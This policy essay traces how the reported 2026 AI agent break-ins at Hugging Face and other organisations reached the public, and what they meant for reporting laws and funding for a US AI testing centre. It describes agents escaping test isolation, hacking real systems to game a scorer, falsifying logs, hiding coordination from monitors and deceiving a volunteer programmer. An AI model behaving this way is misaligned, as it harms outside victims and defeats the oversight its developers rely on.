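| Step | Share that pass | Left from 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 80% | 80 |
| Disclosed | 60% | 48 |
| Noticed | 50% | 24 |
| Attributed to AI | 80% | 19 |
| Traced to a cause that policy can address | 60% | 12 |
| Accepted as the state's job | 60% | 7 |

At least half of the incidents that reach each step pass it, but only 7 in 100 pass all six. Even if 90% passed at every step, only 53 in 100 would remain. Because the shares multiply, raising the share that passes any one step raises the final number in proportion. If companies disclosed 90% of the incidents they detected instead of 60%, about 10 in 100 would pass all six steps instead of 7.

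The steps are not independent, since a severe incident is easier to detect, harder to hide and more likely to make the news. Suppose 20 of the 100 incidents are severe and have a 90% chance of passing each step, while the other 80 are minor and have a 50% chance. The average chance is 58%, and multiplying that figure by itself six times over leaves about 4 incidents. The correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

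(20 × 0.9⁶) + (80 × 0.5⁶) = 12

Of these 12, 11 are severe. Minor incidents and near misses, which might have given an earlier warning, almost all disappear.

Dependence can also reduce the number of incidents that count. A company has most reason to keep quiet about an incident that reveals a serious fault in its own practices, which is the kind of fault a regulator could address. Disclosures also depend on one another, because one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their records, as happened in the summer of 2026.

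### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In these tests a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove that it broke into a system. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it believed it had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another.

The first signs of trouble came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving messages for each other in May and found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They repaired the affected service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had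 set up a new message board.

Over the following days agents broke into Hugging Face, whose monitoring, partly run by AI, detected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company did not know which model had powered it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after a security alert about agents inside its own research network. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. By the next day the story had reached the international press, including the German broadcaster DW, whose article *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) drew on reports from three news agencies.

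The public therefore learned that AI was involved within about a week of the intrusion, and learned whose AI it was five days later. That speed was partly luck. Hugging Face is an AI company unusually well equipped to detect an AI intruder, and OpenAI traced the attack to itself only after its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped at Hugging Face, investigators might have spent months looking for a criminal gang.

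OpenAI then let three outside investigators study how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

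About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

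The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Investigators of AI incidents depend heavily on such records.

Reports differ on whose models broke into Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, writes that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. METR and OpenAI name only OpenAI's models, and Anthropic also describes the incident as OpenAI's. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, identifies the main model as an internal research model in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Johnson's version is therefore almost certainly a mistake. It is an easy one to make because Anthropic disclosed break-ins of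 its own nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. Without the search, these incidents would probably have gone unnoticed.

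Other disclosures followed over the next two months.

| Developer | Target | When the public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July | The developer |
| Meta | One organisation | 5 August | The developer |
| OpenAI | A German programming wiki | Early September | Independent researchers and Reuters |
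| Google | Three companies | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |

Several of these incidents share a cause. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had left internet access open in exercises where the models were supposed to have none. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) cites reports of this fault in a letter to Meta about its incident. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same problem in Google's case, where the fictional company that the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Because the incidents share a cause, counting each developer's disclosure as separate evidence about AI would exaggerate how much anyone had learned.

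Google's three incidents took place in May. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins publicly only in September, after the newspaper report. The delay shows how long legislators can remain unaware of an incident after the developer, the contractor and the victims know about it. Google says it contacted the victims, so the delay does not show that it hid the break-ins from them.

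Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming site over about two months, exchanging tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. When the site's moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. Unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

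On 28 July, security staff at AISI, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to agents that were trying to solve a security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, so this was a near miss in the strict sense.

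AISI, a state body with expert staff and full access to the evidence, took up to three days to notice the incident on its own computers because nobody had built a system to monitor the test while it ran. Its staff found the activity through general network monitoring, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

### AI beyond control or human choices

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House committee on 2 December that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". As Johnson reports, Chilson said people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. In his view, existing law can require these people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they don't.

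Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI ran these tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and it calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the earlier signs that the company failed to act on. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

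But nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that doing so was outside their task before they joined in, and others declined. The agents also adopted goals from one another, and the rate of unauthorised communication had risen during training. Similarly, AISI found that some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, although errors in the test instructions had led some agents in other runs to believe that they could not succeed within the rules.

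Anthropic's incidents fit Chilson's account better than OpenAI's do. Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Yet one of the three models involved continued after recognising that a target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better.

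The two explanations are compatible. The attack may have required both inadequate isolation and the agents' tendency to pursue a goal by any available route, in which case removing either would have prevented it. The disagreement is about which condition people can reliably control. Careful operators may be enough while a developer can predict what its models will try. They are a weaker protection if each new model finds routes that the last one did not, and OpenAI's agents did exploit flaws that nobody had known about.

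Blaming people does not settle whether the state should act, either. At the same hearing, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, also held the companies responsible and argued that they could not excuse themselves by calling their models too powerful to control. He and his colleagues favoured new rules. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to find out where existing laws fall short, and feared that any regulation would be outdated by the time it took effect.

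Existing law has at least one gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of these cases no human had that intent. A court could still find a company negligent. But deciding what counts as reasonable care in testing a model requires knowing what similar models have done and which safeguards work, and a testing body could supply that knowledge. Chilson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to new regulations than to a larger budget for technical expertise.

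Outsiders have not had enough access to resolve the dispute. OpenAI limited METR's inquiry mainly to a single week, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the later intrusion into its own network. It could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note to readers. There were so many records that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

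According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. For some questions, researchers would have to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Only the developer can provide this access, whereas an air accident investigator can examine wreckage without the airline's help.

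Investigators' independence is also a problem. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks groups such as METR must limit their scrutiny to keep the access their work depends on. METR acknowledges in its report that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

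Future investigators may have less evidence. Much of the evidence about motive came from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals considerably less about possible misbehaviour. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) warned OpenAI in a letter that the company's recent choices could make similar investigations harder.

### What incident databases miss

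Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, but they compile them mostly from news reports, so the lists miss events that no journalist has heard of. Until the end of July, none of these lists mentioned Anthropic's three break-ins, though the earliest had happened more than three months before.

The entries can also be wrong. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to summarise news about incidents, produced at least three entries for the German wiki episode. The episode took place in 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the episode with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone counting entries would find three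 incidents in three different years, one of them already listed elsewhere.

Human editors avoid some of these errors but face the same shortage of evidence. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers can add to, has an entry from May 2026 about a Google model that allegedly deleted a large amount of a customer's code and then produced a false report about recovering it. The entry is based on two reports, and Google had not verified the event. An editor who includes such a case may record something that never happened, but one who leaves it out may miss a real incident.

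A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many opportunities there were for one to occur. Anthropic's figures give a rate of about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI's give 1 in 12. But AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and counted any unauthorised action, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across a large and varied set of tests. The difference in rates therefore does not mean that AISI's agents were two thousand times as dangerous.

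Public health agencies have a partial solution to this problem. To track influenza, they ask selected clinics to report each week how many patients they saw and how many of those had flu-like symptoms. Because the clinics and the definition stay the same, a rise probably means more illness and not just more testing. A government could ask each large developer to run a fixed sample of tests every month and report how often agents went outside their permitted limits. This would miss rare events, and models might behave differently if they recognised the tests, but it would not depend on journalists taking an interest or victims noticing an intruder.

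Without such a baseline, it is unclear whether disclosures surged between July and September 2026 because agents had recently become more dangerous or because companies had started looking for incidents. Both are probably true, since models capable of such break-ins were fairly new, and Anthropic and Google disclosed events from the spring.

### Reporting duties and near misses

Reporting laws could remove the dependence on voluntary disclosure, but the existing ones mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes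 death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify under that heading.

California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. The behaviour must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that the falsified transcripts in July met this standard, because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Nolan also reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose them.

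New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan puts the deadline at 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an agent that escapes its test environment but is stopped in time has caused none of these.

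A report to a regulator may also stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident but would not say when it had done so. Confidentiality encourages candour, as the aviation reporting system shows, but legislators who vote on budgets may never hear about an incident that a company has properly reported.

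A reporting rule could instead depend on whether a safeguard failed. If companies had to report whenever an agent got past a control meant to contain it, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But agents often try forbidden things, and a regulator could receive more reports than it can process, as NASA's aviation reporting system does. One compromise would be to require immediate notice when an agent reaches a real outside system, and periodic totals for everything less serious.

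Developers need similar criteria inside their own organisations, because at OpenAI one team saw the early signs and a different team could have acted on them. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Usually, work continues until someone proves that there is a problem. On 16 September, the company also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides whether to make a report even though it has the most to lose from one.

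### When a warning shot works

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. In 2026 some advocates of a halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions for a successful one. The event must be likely to occur and come early enough for a response to help. It must make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people enough to change their minds. People must believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did. It must turn them against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready.

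These advocates doubted that the most discussed candidates would meet all the conditions. A pandemic created with AI's help, for instance, would make a strong impression, but investigators might never prove that AI played a part, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A real event in July 2026 provides a test.

| Condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Occurs | Yes |
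| Early enough | Probably, since it did limited damage |
| Strong impression | Weak outside the technology world, with no injuries and no loss of essential services |
| Sudden | Yes for the public, though signs had built up inside OpenAI since May |
| Surprising | Partly, since security experts had forecast attacks by AI agents |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, from the victim's first announcement |
| Turns people against AI development | Mixed |
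| Policy ready | Yes, including a House bill from June to authorise the American testing centre |

The break-in most clearly met the condition of attribution, which the advocates had expected to be a common obstacle. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The result on public hostility was mixed because people drew two different lessons from the same facts. Members of Congress promised investigations and stricter rules, while the chief executive of Hugging Face called for every defender to have broad access to AI, and OpenAI offered to help security teams use its models. Both responses are consistent with what happened, just as a near miss can be read as a sign of either resilience or vulnerability.

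Hostility to AI development is necessary only if the aim is to stop or slow it. A government can fund oversight of a technology it likes, as the history of aviation shows, and enthusiasm for AI in cyber defence might even help a testing body win money. A better final condition for investment in oversight would be that officials see a task only the state can do.

The list also treats a warning shot as a single event, whereas the disclosures of 2026 came one after another. Repeated disclosures could strengthen the warning, since studies of failed terrorist plots found that further attempted attacks revived concern about terrorism. They could also make break-ins seem normal. When Google confirmed its three incidents in September, part of the news was that it had been one of the last large developers without one. Break-ins may have started to seem normal earlier inside OpenAI. An employee quoted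 in Senator Blumenthal's letter said that the July incident felt like "a big warning shot" from outside, and then mentioned related incidents within the company.

### Whether deaths would make the cause clear

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that even an AI disaster with thousands of victims could fail as a warning, although many people assume that governments would respond decisively if AI killed someone. For example, if an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment let patients die at many hospitals, the first hospital might blame a power cut and the second a faulty software update, while relatives suspected a crime. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The campaigners conclude that the public has to understand the danger beforehand to recognise it when it happens.

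The events of July 2026 support part of this argument. People learned that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had died, so a non-fatal incident can be easier to attribute than a fatal one. The facts were clear, but more than four months later witnesses and legislators still disagreed about what had caused the attack and whose job it was to prevent another.

But deaths can make a difference, since the midair collision near Washington forced a change that years of near misses had not. The collision was obvious, and an independent agency with legal powers began collecting evidence that night. In the hospital case, the harm would be harder to notice because the victims would be scattered and patients in intensive care often die for other reasons. No comparable agency would collect the evidence, and the developer would hold most of the records.

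Covid-19 is the better comparison for an AI disaster with a disputed origin. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, and even the pandemic's death toll did little to increase the ordinary preparedness grants.

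## What governments funded after AI incidents

Governments had begun paying for AI oversight well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes in 2023. By the end of June 2026, the White House had asked Congress to more than double the American institute's budget, and a House committee had approved a bill to establish the institute in law. So some of what looks like a response to the break-ins was already under way.

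### Oversight without an incident

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute at the same time. No AI accident prompted either decision, but ChatGPT had come out a few months before the British announcement, and prominent researchers were warning that more capable systems could be dangerous.

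China included AI in the national emergency plan it revised in early 2025, alongside older hazards such as epidemics. That gives officials a reason to prepare, though Birkland's work on American disaster plans is a warning against treating a plan as proof that a government can respond.

These decisions support the argument that governments don't need an incident to prompt AI oversight. If expert warnings and a visible jump in what the technology can do are enough, advocates who wait for an incident are wasting time. Two events in the United States in 2026 also support the argument. In April, 26 companies, universities and campaign groups asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and its AI centre, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They relied mainly on American competitiveness and NIST's long experience with technical standards,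 and cited no accident. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill to establish the centre in law.

The argument works better for starting oversight than for funding or empowering it. Congress allowed the American institute only up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, and neither institute could compel a developer to hand over a model. Whether 2023 was free of focusing events is also debatable. ChatGPT hurt nobody, but it appeared suddenly, and politicians and the public learned of it at the same time. People who saw it as a sign of greater danger may have reacted much as they would to a near miss.

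The reasons for funding a body can also affect what it does. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies a larger centre as a way to secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Of the extra money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, including for threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". Much of this is still safety testing, but a body funded to help American companies beat foreign competitors may be reluctant to publish unfavourable findings about them.

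### Money and staff at the American centre

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. It survived the change of president even though President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of its early work. It probably helped that the institute's money came through NIST, which had other work and other defenders. Defense Department contracts similarly protected the CERT centre after the Morris worm.

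| Proposal or decision | Date | Amount for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2024 | March 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| Congress, fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $27 million |
| House bill, authorisation for 2027 to 2032 | June 2026 | $20 million a year |
| Amendment to that bill, withdrawn | June 2026 | $100 million a year |

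Every figure in the table predates the break-in. If the planned budget is the baseline, as it was for NASA's asteroid search after Chelyabinsk, a rise to $27 million in fiscal 2027 would not be evidence that the break-in increased spending, because only a larger amount would clearly exceed the plan. The break-in could still matter if it persuades Congress to grant a request Congress would otherwise have cut, but nobody could demonstrate that from the budget alone.

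The House bill would authorise $7 million a year less for the centre than the president requested. An authorised sum is a ceiling, so a bill meant to strengthen the centre could hold its funding below the request. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, admitted that nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts because he was unsure of the right number.

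The $16 million increase that the president requested for the centre is the only programme increase in NIST's submission. The request would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. The centre would gain 34 positions, including five scientists to evaluate models and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. The highest salary among them is $169,279, which is low for people whom AI developers also want to hire. Salaries account for only $3.7 million of the first year's increase because NIST expects about a quarter of the new positions to be empty on average. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and outside services.

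In a June update to their budget presentation, Gates and Szakal give the requested total as $28 million. The difference from $27 million is probably an adjustment for rising costs across NIST's AI work, which Gates and Szakal count as part of the centre's growth. NIST puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million, slightly above the maximum Congress named.

Money may not have been the main constraint. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51.0 million for all its AI work, but NIST committed only $38.2 million of it that year. It had 81 AI positions and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, using carried-over money to supplement that year's $56.0 million appropriation. These figures aren't specific to the centre, which may have spent everything it had. But they suggest that after a sudden increase in funding, it could take a year or more to hire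 staff and get them working.

### Leadership and publications

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its first director left in February 2025. In April 2026 a new director left within days of getting the job, and the replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's departure on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The government's main AI testing body therefore had no permanent head when Congress and the press most needed an official explanation. In November the head of NIST was still the centre's acting director.

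In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2025 the renamed centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre has since stopped publishing, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. It may still be testing models and giving the results to developers and security agencies, which could help prevent an incident. But outsiders can't check unpublished work, and legislators have less evidence that the centre's budget is achieving anything.

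NIST has set targets for the number of evaluation reports the centre publishes, so any further gap in publication will be easy to measure. With the requested budget increase, the target is eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029. On the centre's present budget, it is four in 2027, or one every three months, and five a year by 2029. Over the five years to 2031, the targets total 54 reports with the increase and 23 without it.

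The same submission adopts a government-wide policy against paying to publish research unless a statute requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. NIST presents this as a way to save money on academic publishing, and nothing connects it to the centre's silence in 2026. Under this policy, one advantage of putting the centre into law may be that the statute could require it to publish its findings.

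Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

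Canada's early-warning network for epidemics kept operating after managers began requiring senior approval for its alerts, but it then sent none for more than a year. An AI testing body could likewise grow while becoming less useful to everyone outside the White House. The American agency that crash-tests cars avoids part of this problem by publishing its data, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

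### The fiscal 2027 budget in Congress

Both chambers have drafted spending bills for 2027, and most of the House's work came before the break-in. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress. This is $119 million below the 2026 level, according to the committee's Democrats in their *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

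The House total is almost the same as the $729 million in the president's request. If the AI centre received its full $16 million increase within that total, NIST's other research would lose about $135 million compared with 2026. Scientists working on quantum computing or fire safety would then have a reason to oppose the increase. Being part of a large agency protected the centre when its budget was tiny, but it may limit how fast the centre can grow.

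The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November, almost four months after the break-in became public. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular spending for the departments and agencies it covers. The $27 million request for the AI centre is about one three-thousandth of that, so cost is a poor explanation for refusing it.

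The House and Senate still have to agree on the FY27 appropriations bills, and the stopgap budget runs out on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that funding levels and protective language are unsettled. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, wants stronger wording because it expects the administration to delay or redirect money that Congress has approved, which is a reasonable concern given experience at the CDC.

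### Responses since July 2026

American politicians reacted quickly to the break-in. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill, unveiled two days after OpenAI's announcement, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The table sorts the main responses by what they provide.

| Kind | Response | Date | Position by early December 2026 |
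|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Stopgap budget for the whole government | September | No increase for the centre |
| Legal authority | House "kill switch" bill | July | Not law |
| Legal authority | Containment rules for the FRONTIER Act | August | Not law |
| Legal authority | Two California laws on outside assessment | September | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Legal authority | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | November | Pending, under existing law |
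| Legal authority | SAFE AI Act | November | Outline only |
| Voluntary pledge | White House framework for reviewing models | August | Details unpublished in September |
| Voluntary pledge | Safety pact with leading developers | September | No announced monitoring |
| Statement or inquiry | Senate questions to OpenAI | September | Answers due in October |
| Statement or inquiry | Super Intelligence Force | October | Four leaders, no statutory authority |
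| Statement or inquiry | House caucus on AI safety | November | 26 founding members |

None of these measures gave the centre more money. The federal bills would mostly place duties on developers, as the government did with pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline attack. This matches cybersecurity, where the American and British governments spent most readily on systems they were responsible for. The main victims in 2026 were private organisations, so Congress could plausibly pass new rules for AI companies but give only a modest budget to the people who would have to check compliance.

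Several proposals built on earlier work. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes Representative Suhas Subramanyam's attempt to add rules on containing models to a larger AI bill and get a committee vote in September. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) already contained provisions on frontier AI and the testing centre by 2 June. It would also override many state AI laws, so a legislator who wants a stronger centre might still vote against it.

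The House Science Committee passed the June bill for the centre together with nine other AI bills, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. One of the others would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. The centre's bill (House Science Committee, 2026) also provides for a possible study of whether the centre should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency. The study would advise Congress on funding and legal powers. Proposals were ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened, but that was not enough to produce a law within five months.

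Legislators had other reasons to act besides the break-in. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes talks between senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If they are right, his warning did more to motivate the bill than the attack on Hugging Face. The attack probably made his warning easier to believe, though we can't separate their effects using the available accounts.

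California moved further than Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that lawmakers had introduced in 2025. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither law includes a kill switch, but the two could create an assessment industry with its own reasons to defend them, which would help them last.

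California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A judgment against the company could change how every developer runs its tests without a new statute. But the case may take years and would examine only one company's past conduct, and a court order would not add engineers to a government's staff.

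The federal executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. In August the White House gave a handful of technology companies the outline of a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the details. More than two dozen campaigners from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it. In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A pledge can take effect immediately, which is useful after an incident, but a company can quietly break it if nobody outside knows the terms or checks the results.

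Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, a few days after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four officials lead it, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The Cyber Safety Review Board began with more detailed instructions and still lost all its members in a single day. The force may coordinate agencies well while the president takes an interest, but a successor could easily end it.

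Support in Congress for some kind of action is bipartisan. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the new House caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. The founders plan to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after future incidents. They cite the July breach and midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to handle it. Voters who trust neither party might reward one that earned their trust, but the polling doesn't show whether they would notice or care about a testing body's budget.

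Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, produced the outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to conduct research autonomously, and work with government and outside researchers. Violators could face civil penalties. According to Johnson, House Democrats promised at a hearing on 2 December that investigations and new rules would follow from January, when the next Congress begins.

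Five months is too short to show whether governments will sustain their investment. A bill that seems stalled in December may still pass in the spring, and a budget increase approved then may be reversed by 2029. The events so far show only that the break-in led to attention, proposals and pledges much sooner than to funding.

### The case for using existing law

Republicans and industry groups at the December hearing argued that the government should enforce existing laws before writing new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who traced the break-ins to human decisions, wanted agencies to be more aggressive. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can investigate AI companies for deceptive trade practices. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed to laws against fraud, theft and hacking, and expected a new regulation to take two or three years.

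The record in cybersecurity gives Burlison some support. The 2022 incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure still imposed no duties on companies in November 2026. AI has changed much faster than pipelines or power stations, so detailed rules about today's test environments could be useless by the time they took effect. Large developers would also find it easier than small ones to comply with them.

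But slow rule-making is as much a reason to write broad duties, or to start early, as a reason not to regulate. A duty to keep agents within their permitted limits, for example, doesn't have to specify how. Enforcing existing law also depends on facts that developers control. The FTC may have a case against a company that promises customers it isolates its tests and then doesn't, but the agency has to find out what the company promised and did. An unpublished voluntary framework gives regulators little to enforce. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to publish their safety frameworks, which would make Chilson's approach more practical.

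Views on oversight differ within parties and within the AI industry. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested changing the federal hacking law so that developers could be criminally liable for break-ins by their AI agents. He also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack as part of a planned Senate investigation. OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money. But OpenAI faces investigations and differing state laws, so it has its own reasons to want a single federal standard, and its support doesn't show that the rules it prefers would be strict enough.

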